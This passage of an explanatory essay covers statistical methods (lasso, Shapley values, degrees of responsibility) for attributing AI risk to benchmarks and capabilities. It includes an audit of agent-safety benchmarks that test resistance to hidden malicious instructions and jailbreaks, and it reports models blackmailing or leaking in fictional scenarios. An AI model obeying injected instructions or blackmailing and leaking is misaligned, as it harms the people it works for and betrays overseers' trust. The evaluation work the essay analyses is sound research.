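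### Lasso, ridge and elastic net

Analysts often have more benchmarks than they can put into an ordinary regression. With ten models and nine benchmarks, the regression would fit any set of risk scores perfectly, including random ones. Analysts commonly add a penalty for large coefficients, which makes the fit less close but leaves fewer or smaller coefficients.

The *lasso* penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes. It minimises half the average squared error plus λ times that sum, where λ is the strength of the penalty. This sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, so the lasso also selects which benchmarks to keep. In the example:

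- If λ is above 0.70, both coefficients are zero.
- When λ falls below 0.70, A enters with a coefficient of 0.70 − λ.
- B enters only when the part of the risk that A leaves unexplained is related to B strongly enough to be worth the penalty. That requires 0.65 − 0.9(0.70 − λ) to be greater than λ, which happens when λ is below 0.20.

For any penalty between 0.20 and 0.70, the lasso therefore keeps A and drops B. Some definitions of the lasso omit the factor of one half, which doubles this range to 0.40 to 1.40. At a penalty of 0.3, for example, A has a coefficient of 0.40 and B has a coefficient of zero, although B alone predicts the risk nearly as well as A.

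If B's correlation had been higher than A's, the lasso would have kept B and dropped A. Even if the true correlations are 0.70 for A and 0.65 for B, B would have the higher correlation in roughly a quarter of new samples of 20 models. So when the lasso drops a benchmark, it may only be because a similar benchmark had a higher correlation in that sample.

In general, the lasso tends to keep one of a group of highly correlated predictors more or less arbitrarily, as Zou and Hastie (2005) point out in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. If two predictors are identical, the lasso has no unique solution, because any split of the weight between them fits equally well.

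Stability selection reruns the lasso on many random subsets of the data and counts how often it keeps each predictor. This can make matters worse when predictors are correlated. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) calls the problem "vote-splitting". Suppose A and B are correlated benchmarks, and the lasso keeps A in 50 of 100 runs and B in the other 50. If it keeps C, a weaker benchmark unrelated to either, in 70 runs, C ranks highest even though every run kept either A or B.

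*Ridge regression* penalises the sum of the squared coefficients instead. Squaring penalises one large coefficient more than two medium ones with the same total, so ridge spreads the weight over similar predictors without dropping any. With a penalty strength of 0.5 (the penalty is 0.5/2 times the sum of squares), it gives A a coefficient of 0.32 and B a coefficient of 0.24.

Ridge splits the weight more evenly than the lasso, but much of that evenness comes from the penalty. If B's correlation with the risk were exactly 0.63, B would add nothing to A's prediction. Ordinary regression would then give B a coefficient of zero, but ridge would still give it 0.22. Ridge therefore tends to hide the difference between two similar benchmarks, whereas a lasso tends to overstate it.

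Zou and Hastie's *elastic net* combines the ridge and lasso penalties. Like the lasso, it can drop predictors, but it tends to keep or drop similar ones together. If the researchers add the ridge penalty of 0.5 to the lasso, B enters when the lasso penalty falls below about 0.58, instead of 0.20. Zou and Hastie proved that the coefficients of two predictors get closer together as the correlation between them approaches 1. They developed the method partly for genetics, where a scientist may want the whole group of genes that act together rather than one representative.

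*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) used an elastic net to find out which language models make good reward models, which developers train to score other models' answers. The data covered 40 models, 33 benchmarks and a few training statistics, such as the number of parameters. The elastic net kept five predictors: two programming benchmarks, one benchmark on toxic language, one on following instructions, and the number of parameters.

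The combined prediction identified the best 5 to 10 models noticeably better than any single benchmark did. The paper also matches the five predictors to the kinds of task on which it tested the reward models, pairing programming with reasoning and the toxicity benchmark with safety. This matching is much less secure than the prediction. ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, had the strongest correlation with reward-model quality of any benchmark, yet the elastic net left it out, presumably because the five predictors already covered most of what ANLI could predict. The omission of ANLI and the inclusion of two programming benchmarks therefore aren't evidence of how much either skill matters for a reward model.

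### Noisy controls

Regression can miss a real unique contribution, as discussed so far, but it can also produce a false one. When researchers say they have "controlled for" general capability, they have controlled for a score that measures it with some error. Other benchmarks can be correlated with the part of general capability that the score misses, and this can make them appear to contribute something unique.

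Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate this with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools over 120 summer days. Hot weather increases both, so they were correlated, at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, as it should. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt left a correlation of 0.33, which was still highly significant. The ratings had a *reliability* of 0.4, meaning that 40% of their variation reflected the real temperature and the rest was noise. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, ice cream sales falsely appeared to predict deaths "over and above" heat.

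The same thing can happen with benchmarks that are much more reliable. Suppose A and B both measure general capability and nothing else of relevance, each with a reliability of 0.8, and general capability has a correlation of 0.8 with the risk. Then:

- The correlation between A and B is 0.8.
- Each benchmark's correlation with the risk is 0.8 × √0.8, or 0.716.
- The partial correlation of B with the risk, given A, is (0.716 − 0.8 × 0.716) / √[(1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.716²)], or 0.34.

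B measures nothing that A doesn't, but it seems to contribute separately because two noisy measurements of general capability give a better estimate than one. If the researchers could control for general capability itself, the partial correlation would be zero. A researcher who had labelled B "security knowledge" would probably report that security knowledge predicts break-ins even after controlling for programming.

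More data make this error more likely. With 20 models, a partial correlation of 0.34 would be statistically significant about 30% of the time, and with 100 models about 94% of the time. Larger samples reduce random error but not the bias caused by noise in the control, so the estimate varies less around the wrong value. Westfall and Yarkoni found the same pattern when they calculated how often researchers would conclude that two measures of a single trait reflect two distinct traits. With reliabilities of 0.8 and a true correlation of 0.5 between trait and outcome, researchers would make this mistake in more than 65% of samples of 300.

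Reliability here means how well a score measures general capability, so it can be as low as 0.8 even for a benchmark with thousands of questions. Such a benchmark will give a model nearly the same score every time, but that score can still depend on things like the required answer format or a developer's interest in that type of question. In the factor analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues, one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks, so the average benchmark had a reliability of about 0.75 as a measure of that factor.

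This kind of noise could explain the entire original example. Its three correlations (0.9, 0.70 and 0.65) are what the researchers would see if both benchmarks measured one ability, A with a reliability of 0.97 and B with a reliability of 0.84, and that ability had a correlation of 0.71 with the risk. A would then correlate more strongly with the risk because it measures the ability more accurately, not because of programming.

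Westfall and Yarkoni recommend models that explicitly include measurement error. When researchers have several measures of each trait, they can estimate the trait from what those measures have in common and use that estimate as the predictor. Westfall and Yarkoni tried this on data from 604 adults who had taken two personality questionnaires. In ordinary regressions, the two questionnaires' extraversion scores often seemed to predict behaviour independently of each other, but they almost never did once the model allowed for measurement error.

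Researchers with only one measure can assume a range of reliabilities for it and check whether the conclusion holds. In the example with two equally reliable benchmarks, B's partial correlation falls from 0.34 to 0.23 if A's assumed reliability is 0.9, and to zero if it is 0.8. This check takes little work, and a claim about a specific capability is weak if it depends on assuming that the control is measured almost perfectly.

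But the correction requires a lot of data. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated a strong confounder and a true partial correlation of 0.3. To have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation, a study needed about 80 participants if the control was perfectly reliable, 180 if its reliability was 0.8, and 1,200 if it was 0.4. For a true partial correlation of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.8, a study needed 1,600 participants, which is more than the number of independent models any dangerous-capability study will have.

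### Suppressor variables

A benchmark can get a large coefficient even if it has no correlation with the risk. Statisticians call such a benchmark a *suppressor*. Suppose a hacking benchmark marks answers wrong when a model formats them badly, and formatting has no effect on real break-ins. A benchmark of formatting skill would then have no correlation with the risk. But giving the formatting benchmark a negative weight would correct the hacking score for formatting, and so improve the prediction.

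*Tools to support interpreting multiple regression in the face of multicollinearity* describes a case with three predictors whose correlations with the outcome are 0.50, 0 and 0.25. Their coefficients are 0.52, −0.20 and 0.17, so the predictor that is uncorrelated with the outcome has a larger coefficient in absolute value than the one with a correlation of 0.25. In the hacking example, a policymaker who saw only the coefficients might think teaching models to format their answers badly would make them more dangerous.

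### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

Many of these problems arose in a real study of AI models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks that are supposed to measure how safely a model behaves as an agent:

- R-Judge asks a model to decide whether records of other agents' actions are safe.
- InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists malicious instructions hidden in the information it reads.
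- AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent will complete.
- AgentDojo also tests resistance to hidden instructions, but Wang and colleagues ran it on only five models, too few to be informative.

They tested up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025. They measured capability by averaging each model's scores on MMLU and the science test GPQA. They chose three outcomes from outside the four benchmarks: success at customer-service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios (which they call misalignment safety), and refusal of harmful requests from users who try to bypass a model's safeguards (jailbreak safety). Higher scores are better or safer on every measure.

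The first row below gives the plain rank correlation between capability and each outcome. The other rows give partial correlations that control for capability. *Specificity* is the share of safe records that a model classifies as safe, and *balanced accuracy* is the mean of its accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe records.

| Predictor | Task success | Misalignment safety | Jailbreak safety |
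|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (plain correlation) | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge, specificity | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Only one of the partial correlations is clearly different from zero, the 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety. Its 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, when Wang and colleagues account for models from the same developer being related. Noise in the capability control is unlikely to explain this correlation. MMLU and GPQA certainly miss some capabilities, such as planning and using tools, but a confounder has to be related to both measurements, and measured capability had almost no correlation with jailbreak safety. The more likely explanation is that both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so a high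 correlation mainly confirms that they measure similar things.

The other partial correlations do not show that these benchmarks are unrelated to the outcomes. Eighteen models completed all three of the larger benchmarks. With that many models, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62, but only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.4. A study of this size would usually miss A's partial correlation of 0.35 in the example.

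Small samples can also produce spurious correlations. With results for seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm, which suggested that models good at recognising safe behaviour were more willing to do harm. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about what chance would produce if the two scores were unrelated. The 18-model correlation is also unstable, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models are left out.

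The choice of scoring rule had a large effect too. R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its warnings are right. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while specificity, from the same answers to the same questions, had a correlation of 0.16. Someone asking whether R-Judge measures safety or just capability could get either answer. (F1 has another weakness. A program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.)

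The −0.44 correlation is probably the most worrying figure in the table, because it implies that more capable models were more likely to blackmail or leak. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues checked it by adding 19 newer models to the original 21. The correlation was −0.16 across all 40 models and +0.07 across the 19 new ones. The result depended on which models were in the sample, as did the benchmark correlations that reversed on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

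The larger sample did not clearly refute the original finding. The estimated change was 0.27, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to +0.78, so there may have been no real change. The original correlation was also too uncertain to rule out zero. The audit better supports a comparison between outcomes. Among the 20 models with both results, more capable models tended to have higher task success and lower misalignment safety, and the gap between those two correlations stayed large whichever developer Wang and colleagues left out. They didn't measure task success for the newer models, so we don't know whether that gap would persist.

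The correlation between capability and misalignment safety was +0.71 for five Anthropic models and +0.59 for eight from OpenAI, but −0.90 for five from Alibaba's Qwen family and −1.00 for four from Mistral. Although these groups are tiny, individual models with similar capability scores also differed widely in misalignment safety. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.99, xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. The knowledge that MMLU and GPQA test can't explain those differences. They could reflect how each developer trained its models to behave, or abilities that the two tests don't measure.

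## Dividing credit among overlapping or interacting capabilities

In the example with 20 models, programming (benchmark A) and security knowledge (benchmark B) together explain 49% of the variation in break-ins, but either one could account for most of that. Regression gives no basis for splitting the shared part. People who have to report each capability's contribution often want a split anyway, and many use the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants.

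### Shapley values

The idea is to let the contributors join one at a time, credit each one with whatever it adds on joining, and average over every possible order. For benchmarks, the amount added is usually the increase in R². With two benchmarks there are only two orders:

- If A joins first, it adds 0.490. B then raises the total from 0.490 to 0.492, so it adds 0.002.
- If B joins first, it adds 0.4225, and A then adds 0.070.

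A's Shapley value is the average of 0.490 and 0.070, or 0.280. B's is the average of 0.4225 and 0.002, or 0.212. The two add up to 0.492, the R² of the full regression.

For *p* contributors, the Shapley value of contributor *i* is a sum over every set *S* of the others:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here *v* is the value that a set of contributors produces, |S| is the number of contributors in *S*, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*.

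*What makes you unique?* (Seiler, Mase and Owen, 2021) lists the four conditions from which Shapley derived this formula. The shares must add up to the total. Two contributors that always add the same amount must get the same share. A contributor that never adds anything must get zero. If the analyst adds two games together, each contributor's share in the combined game must equal the sum of its shares in the two games. No other rule satisfies all four conditions, which is why people often describe Shapley values as fair. But a redundant benchmark does not qualify for a zero share, because it adds something whenever it joins before the benchmarks that make it redundant.

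Lindeman, Merenda and Gold applied this averaging to R² in a 1980 textbook, apparently without drawing on game theory, and statisticians call the result LMG after them. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban, 2026) reports that researchers in several fields then reinvented it under different names. It was slow to catch on, probably because it requires a regression for every subset of benchmarks, which means 1,024 regressions for ten benchmarks.

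Shapley values don't make the ranking of A and B any more certain than regression coefficients do, although they look more stable. A's coefficient was nearly six times B's, while its Shapley value is only about a third larger. With two benchmarks, the difference between the Shapley values always equals the difference between the benchmarks' squared correlations with the risk (here 0.490 − 0.4225), however strongly the benchmarks correlate with each other. As before, that gap is well within sampling error for 20 models.

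Shapley values also divide up whatever the regression explains by chance. With ten models and nine benchmarks whose scores were random numbers, the Shapley values would add up to 100%, and the average benchmark would receive 11% of the credit for a risk unrelated to it. None of the shares could be negative, so nothing in the output would look wrong.

### Dominance analysis and other rules

Psychologists tend to know the Shapley value calculation as part of dominance analysis, which David Budescu introduced in *Dominance Analysis* (1993). The method first compares benchmarks in pairs. Benchmark A dominates benchmark B if adding A would raise R² more than adding B would, in every model that contains neither. If neither dominates, the analyst can compare the average amounts they add to R². The overall average for a benchmark is its Shapley value.

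The strict comparison can show that the ranking of two benchmarks depends on which others are in the set, which a single number can't show. In the example, A dominates B because 0.490 is more than 0.4225 and there are no other benchmarks. With 12 benchmarks, there would be 1,024 comparisons for each pair, and A might come out ahead in most of them but behind whenever another programming test was already in the model. These comparisons also need error bars, because a new sample of AI models could reverse them.

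LMG gives every order equal weight, but other weightings are possible. *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (Grömping, 2007) compares LMG with Feldman's PMVD method, which gives more weight to orders in which the strongest predictors enter early. In the example, PMVD gives A 0.478 and B 0.014. The same three correlations therefore give A 57% of the credit under LMG and 97% under PMVD.

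Feldman designed PMVD so that a predictor with a regression coefficient of zero always gets a share of zero. LMG can give such a predictor a positive share. If B's correlation with the risk is 0.63, its coefficient is zero, but LMG would still give it 0.198 of the 0.490 of variance explained, or 40%.

Whether a capability deserves credit when its benchmark is redundant depends on what causes what. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives an example with a chain of three variables, where each influences the next and the last influences the outcome. Once the last variable is known, the other two add no information about the outcome, yet their Shapley values are 11% and 28% of the explained variation. Suppose that programming ability improves code reading, which improves flaw finding, which leads to break-ins. A benchmark for finding flaws would make a programming benchmark redundant for predicting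 break-ins, but a model that couldn't program would be worse at finding flaws and so would break in less often. Programming would therefore deserve some credit.

Now suppose the chain runs the other way, so that skill at finding flaws makes models better at reading code, which in turn makes them better at programming. Programming would then have no influence on break-ins, yet the correlations, and therefore the Shapley values, could be exactly the same as before. Grömping makes this point with a similar pair of diagrams. She prefers LMG for causal questions because its more equal shares reflect uncertainty about the causal structure. That is reasonable as a precaution, but a share of 11% is then a compromise between the possibility that programming matters quite a lot and the possibility that it doesn't matter at all.

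### Adding a copy of a benchmark

Suppose the researchers add a third benchmark, A2, that is an exact copy of A. It contains no new information, so R² stays at 0.492. The three benchmarks can join in six orders. B adds 0.4225 in the two orders where it joins first and 0.002 in the other four, so its Shapley value is 0.4225/3 + 0.002 × 2/3, or 0.142. A and A2 get 0.175 each, or 0.350 together.

Running the programming test twice raises programming's share of the credit from 57% to 71%. The benchmark that joins first is credited with all of the shared contribution, so a capability with two tests has two chances of receiving that credit. B joined first in half of the orders before the copy was added, and now joins first in a third. Seiler and colleagues derive the same change of weights, from 1/2 to 1/3, in a study of which personal details make people identifiable. One of their examples is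 an e-mail address and a phone number, which are near-duplicates in many data sets.

If the researchers copy B instead, the two copies of B together get 0.282 and A gets 0.210, so security knowledge now appears to be the bigger contributor. An analyst could therefore make either capability appear bigger by choosing which one to test twice.

The copy doesn't have to be exact. If A2 correlates with A at 0.96, as BBH does with MMLU-Pro, and has the same correlations as A with everything else, B's Shapley value is again 0.142 and the two programming tests together get 0.359.

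Adding copies of a test raises the total credit given to the capability it measures but lowers the credit given to each test. With nine copies of A, programming would have 0.448 of the 0.492, but each copy would have only 0.050, barely more than B's 0.044. Someone reading a list of the ten benchmarks would see ten small contributions and might conclude that none of them mattered much. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) gives the general result that each identical predictor's share shrinks in proportion to their number. It objects that the importance of one variable among perfectly correlated ones could not be determined from any data, so a good method should report unlimited uncertainty, whereas the Shapley value is a definite number.

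Economists have studied copying because people can use it to cheat. When several sellers supply training data for a model and a Shapley formula sets their pay, a seller could register the same data under two names. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that this raises the seller's total pay when copies add nothing and contributions overlap, and that the first copy brings the largest gain. It also proves that the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out resist this trick. The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every set of other contributors instead of every order. Leave-one-out credits each contributor with the amount the total falls when that contributor alone drops out, which for benchmarks is the unique contribution.

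| Rule | A | B | Both copies of A | B after copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.280 | 0.212 | 0.350 | 0.142 |
| Banzhaf | 0.280 | 0.212 | 0.280 | 0.107 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.002 |

In this example, copying A brings programming no extra credit under the Banzhaf value, but it still halves B's credit, and the shares no longer add up to R². This works for deterring dishonest sellers, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to compare security knowledge with programming.

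Leave-one-out leaves B's credit unchanged but reduces the credit of both copies of A to zero. Each copy is redundant only while the other is present, so the zeros don't mean that programming has no connection with break-ins. Deleting both copies would lower R² by 0.070. *Feature Importance* (2023) concludes that Shapley values take much more computation than leave-one-out and offer little beyond it. That conclusion is fair for someone pruning a list of predictors one at a time, but it is less convincing when several tests measure one ability, because leave-one-out can then give that ability no credit.

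Zheng and Raskutti's method, MinShap, looks for redundant predictors by adding them in the same orders as Shapley but taking each one's smallest contribution instead of its average. Under a condition they call null monotonicity, a predictor that adds nothing to some set of others still adds nothing when that set grows, and the minimum is zero exactly when leave-one-out is zero. Suppressors, such as the formatting benchmark that corrects a hacking score, violate this condition. The benchmark adds nothing when it joins first but something when it joins after the hacking score, so MinShap would classify it as redundant even though dropping it would make the prediction worse.

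The same problem arises when people give credit to whole AI models. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) proves that a model can have a positive Shapley value even if a mixture of other models reproduces its behaviour exactly. The paper explains that the Shapley value is meant for sharing rewards, which is a different problem from finding out which models one can remove without loss.

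### Grouping benchmarks before dividing

The simplest way to handle copies is to group related benchmarks and treat each group as a single contributor. With A and A2 in one group and B in another, the values return to 0.280 for the first group and 0.212 for the second, and adding more copies of A to its group would not change them. If the analyst also wants a value for each benchmark, *Why Groups Matter* (2024) describes the Owen value, which applies Shapley's method again within each group and would give each copy of A 0.140.

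Group shares can still add up to the whole. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (Kwon, Lee and Pouliot, 2024) uses them to explain why an economic model gives different results under two sets of assumptions, and reports each group's contribution as a fraction of the total difference. An AI developer could divide the difference between two versions of a model in a similar way.

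The results depend on how the benchmarks are grouped, however, and the data don't determine the grouping. Groups sorted by subject will still overlap a lot, because scores correlate almost as strongly across subjects as within them. If an analyst instead groups any benchmarks with a correlation of 0.9 or more, A and B will be in the same group, which will get the full 0.492. That result is accurate, but it can't be used to compare programming with security knowledge.

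Grouping removes the effect of how many tests exist for each capability, but it doesn't determine how to divide the contribution that the groups share. It is probably most useful when each group corresponds to something a developer could restrict or train differently as a unit, and when the analyst chooses the groups before seeing each one's share of the credit.

### When either skill is enough and when both are necessary

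The discussion so far has been about dividing the share of variation that benchmarks explain among those benchmarks. Capabilities can also combine in different ways to produce the harm itself, and a correlation between their scores doesn't show how they combine.

In one hypothetical case, a model can get into a company's network by either exploiting a software flaw or tricking an employee into revealing a password, so either skill is enough. In another, no employee can be tricked, so the model needs both the skill to find an unknown flaw and the skill to write a program that exploits it.

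Suppose a successful break-in has a value of 1 and a model has both skills. If either skill is enough, the first skill added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. If both are necessary, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. The Shapley value averages a skill's contribution over the two orders, so it is 1/2 for each skill in both cases.

If a developer can remove only one skill, doing so ends the break-ins when both skills are necessary but changes nothing when either is enough, because the model uses the other. The equal shares of 1/2 divide the credit correctly, since the skills play identical roles, but the developer can't use these shares to decide what to do.

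The difference between having two interchangeable skills and needing both is smaller when the skills work only some of the time. Suppose each of two skills succeeds half the time, independently of the other. A model that can try both and needs only one to work succeeds 75% of the time, and removing one skill lowers that to 50%, a reduction of one third. A model that needs both to work succeeds 25% of the time, and removing either lowers that to zero. In each case, the Shapley values still divide the total equally between the two skills.

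Data on existing models may not show whether either skill is enough for a break-in or both are necessary. Suppose ten models have both skills, ten have neither, and only the ten with both break in. Both explanations fit this result. To tell them apart, a researcher needs models with only one of the skills. If half of all models have each skill and the two skills have a correlation of 0.9, only about one model in 20 has exactly one.

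Real attacks combine capabilities that are each required with capabilities that can substitute for each other. Suppose an attack requires skill at exploitation, plus either of two methods of finding flaws. The Shapley value assigns 2/3 of the credit to exploitation and 1/6 to each method. Removing exploitation stops the attack, and so does removing both methods, but removing only one method has no effect. A developer who tests removals only one at a time would wrongly conclude that finding flaws is irrelevant.

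### Degrees of responsibility

Philosophers call an event overdetermined when it has several causes and each would have been enough on its own. People commonly test whether something caused an event by asking whether the event would still have happened without it, but this test gives awkward results for overdetermined events. Suppose two children throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. If either rock had missed, the other would still have broken the bottle, so the test implies that neither throw broke it.

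*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) handles this by considering changes to the circumstances. A throw counts as a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some change in the situation, such as the other child not throwing. (The full definition adds conditions to rule out spurious causes.) The throw's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on it. Each throw needs one change, so each has a degree of 1/2.

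Their other main example is an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is critical, so N is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote became critical, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

Applied to the two network cases, this measure distinguishes what the Shapley value does not:

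| Measure | Either skill is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from one skill alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each skill | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Harm prevented by removing one skill | 0 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility of each skill | 1/2 | 1 |

Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1, so they can't be used to divide a total. When both skills are necessary, for example, each has a degree of 1 and the sum is 2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that these degrees don't behave like probabilities either, even though they lie between 0 and 1.

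Degrees of responsibility measure how much backup there is. Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers can use them to describe fault tolerance. If each of three components has a degree of 1/3, the system will survive the loss of any two. Engineers usually want that backup, but someone trying to prevent an attack wants the reverse, because a skill with a degree of 1/3 is one of at least three that a developer would have to remove to stop the attack.

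Each measure in the table therefore suits a different purpose. Someone deciding whether a model with only one of the skills is safe to release needs to know the harm from that skill alone. Shapley values divide a fixed total among contributors, so they suit a summary of where an increase in risk came from. A developer considering a specific change to a model needs to know the effect of removal, and the degree of responsibility shows roughly how many such changes it would take.

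Responsibility also depends on what actually happened. If one child's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, Chockler and Halpern's more detailed model counts only that throw as a cause, even though the other rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Similarly, if a model has both skills but got in with a stolen password, its skill at exploiting software didn't cause that break-in. An investigator can learn which skill the model used from its logs, but not from its benchmark scores.

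Chockler and Halpern use *blame* for cases of uncertainty, and define it as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner without knowing which of them has the only live bullet. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. An evaluator who thought the two network cases equally likely could average the same way and get 3/4 for each skill. Both measures ignore what people intended and what else they could have done, so neither is a moral verdict.

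### A two-step attack

When AI improves several steps of an attack at once, the split of credit also depends on the scale used to measure the increase in risk. Suppose an attack has two steps, discovering a flaw and exploiting it. Without AI, an attacker succeeds at discovery with probability 0.2 and at exploitation with probability 0.1. With AI, both probabilities are 0.4. The chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from 0.02 to 0.16, an increase of 0.14.

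- If discovery improves first, the chance rises from 0.02 to 0.04. Exploitation then takes it to 0.16, adding 0.12.
- If exploitation improves first, the chance rises from 0.02 to 0.08, adding 0.06. Discovery then adds 0.08.

The Shapley value of discovery is 0.05, the average of 0.02 and 0.08, and the Shapley value of exploitation is 0.09, the average of 0.12 and 0.06. Discovery is therefore credited with 36% of the increase and exploitation with 64%.

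The alternative is to take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. AI doubles the success rate for discovery and quadruples it for exploitation, so the attack becomes eight times as likely to succeed. Discovery's share is log 2 / log 8, or 33%, and exploitation's is log 4 / log 8, or 67%. There is no need to average over different orderings, because doubling adds log 2 whether it is counted first or second.

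The two scales give similar results here, but they can differ a lot when a step is nearly impossible without AI. If the success rate for exploitation without AI were 0.001 instead of 0.1, discovery's share would be 25% on the raw scale and 10% on the log scale. If it were zero, the raw shares would still be 25% and 75%, but the log shares would be undefined because zero has no logarithm. The log scale is therefore unsuitable for attacks that nobody could carry out without AI.

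Neither set of shares measures the effect of undoing one improvement. If a safeguard removed only the help with discovery, the chance of success would fall from 0.16 to 0.08, which reverses 57% of the increase. Removing only the help with exploitation would reverse 86%. The two percentages add up to more than 100% because each improvement increases the effect of the other. A policymaker who took discovery's 36% share as the benefit of blocking help with discovery would underestimate that benefit considerably.

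### SaferAI's cyber risk models

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, applied the log method to more realistic attacks in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates the yearly damage in dollars by multiplying four risk factors:

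- the number of attackers
- the number of attempts each attacker makes per year
- the probability that an attempt succeeds
- the damage from each success

An attack's probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step it requires. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, such as gaining initial access or moving from one computer to another. A companion paper, Murray, Barrett and colleagues' *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), gives one reason to model whole attacks, which is that capabilities interact, so one that causes little concern when considered alone may cause much more when considered with another.

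No data link benchmark scores to most of these factors, so the numbers come from expert judgement. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts estimated each factor for AI systems of increasing ability, then discussed and revised their answers. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates while playing five different experts, and a human expert checked them for implausible values. Murray and colleagues then compared a world in which attackers get no real help from AI with one in which they have the best AI of October 2025 and one in which they have AI that can solve even the hardest tasks the study used from its two benchmarks.

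To divide the change in risk among the factors, they calculated Shapley values for the logarithm of total risk:

f(z) = log [ product of U(j) for factors in z × product of B(k) for the rest ]

Here *z* is the set of factors that have already changed, U(j) is the average estimate for a factor with AI, and B(k) is the average without it. As in the two-step attack, each factor's Shapley value reduces to the logarithm of the amount by which AI multiplies that factor. Murray and colleagues use logarithms because their factors multiply, whereas Shapley values add, and because the calculation is quick. They also think that, on the raw scale, a factor essential to the attack may get too little credit because some of its credit goes to other factors.

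The last reason is partly right. Logarithms stop one factor's credit from depending on the others, but in the two-step example, discovery received a smaller share on the log scale than on the raw one even though it was as necessary as exploitation. The method also relies on every factor being necessary. Some steps in SaferAI's models succeed if any of several techniques works, and the logarithm of such a risk is not a sum of separate parts.

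A factor that accounted for most of the change in one of the nine scenarios could be unimportant in another, or even reduce the risk. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, and the Claude-generated explanations included limits such as attackers' infrastructure and the danger of getting caught. Gaining initial access, running malicious code and causing the final damage were among the most influential attack steps, but they also showed no consistent pattern across scenarios.

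Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, with good reason. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the AI of 2025 appeared to lower the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's prediction that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers. But Claude's ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those estimated for a world without AI, which lowered the averages even where Claude predicted little change. Some of the negative shares therefore probably reflect how Claude expresses uncertainty.

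Claude's estimates may also have skewed the positive shares. In the ransomware scenario that both human experts and Claude assessed, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If it made the same error in the other scenarios, the shares are too large for the probability of success and too small for the number of attackers and the damage they do. The finding that no factor dominates would be easier to trust if human experts had estimated more than one scenario.

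Murray and colleagues divide each Shapley value by the sum of all the absolute values, so that increases and decreases don't cancel out. The published percentages can therefore be large even where AI has little effect on the total risk. If AI doubled the number of attackers and halved the damage from each successful attack, for example, the percentages would be +50% and −50%, although the total risk hadn't changed.

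These shares also belong to risk factors, not to capabilities or benchmarks. Knowing that 40% of an increase comes from the number of attackers does not show which skill attracted them. SaferAI linked each factor to AI through a single benchmark. It mostly used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, for factors that involve cryptography or creative use of tools. For factors that involve exploitation and working systems, it mostly used BountyBench, which tests whether AI can find, exploit or repair 40 real software flaws. No suitable benchmark existed for steps that depend on deceiving people, so SaferAI used one of these two for those steps as well.

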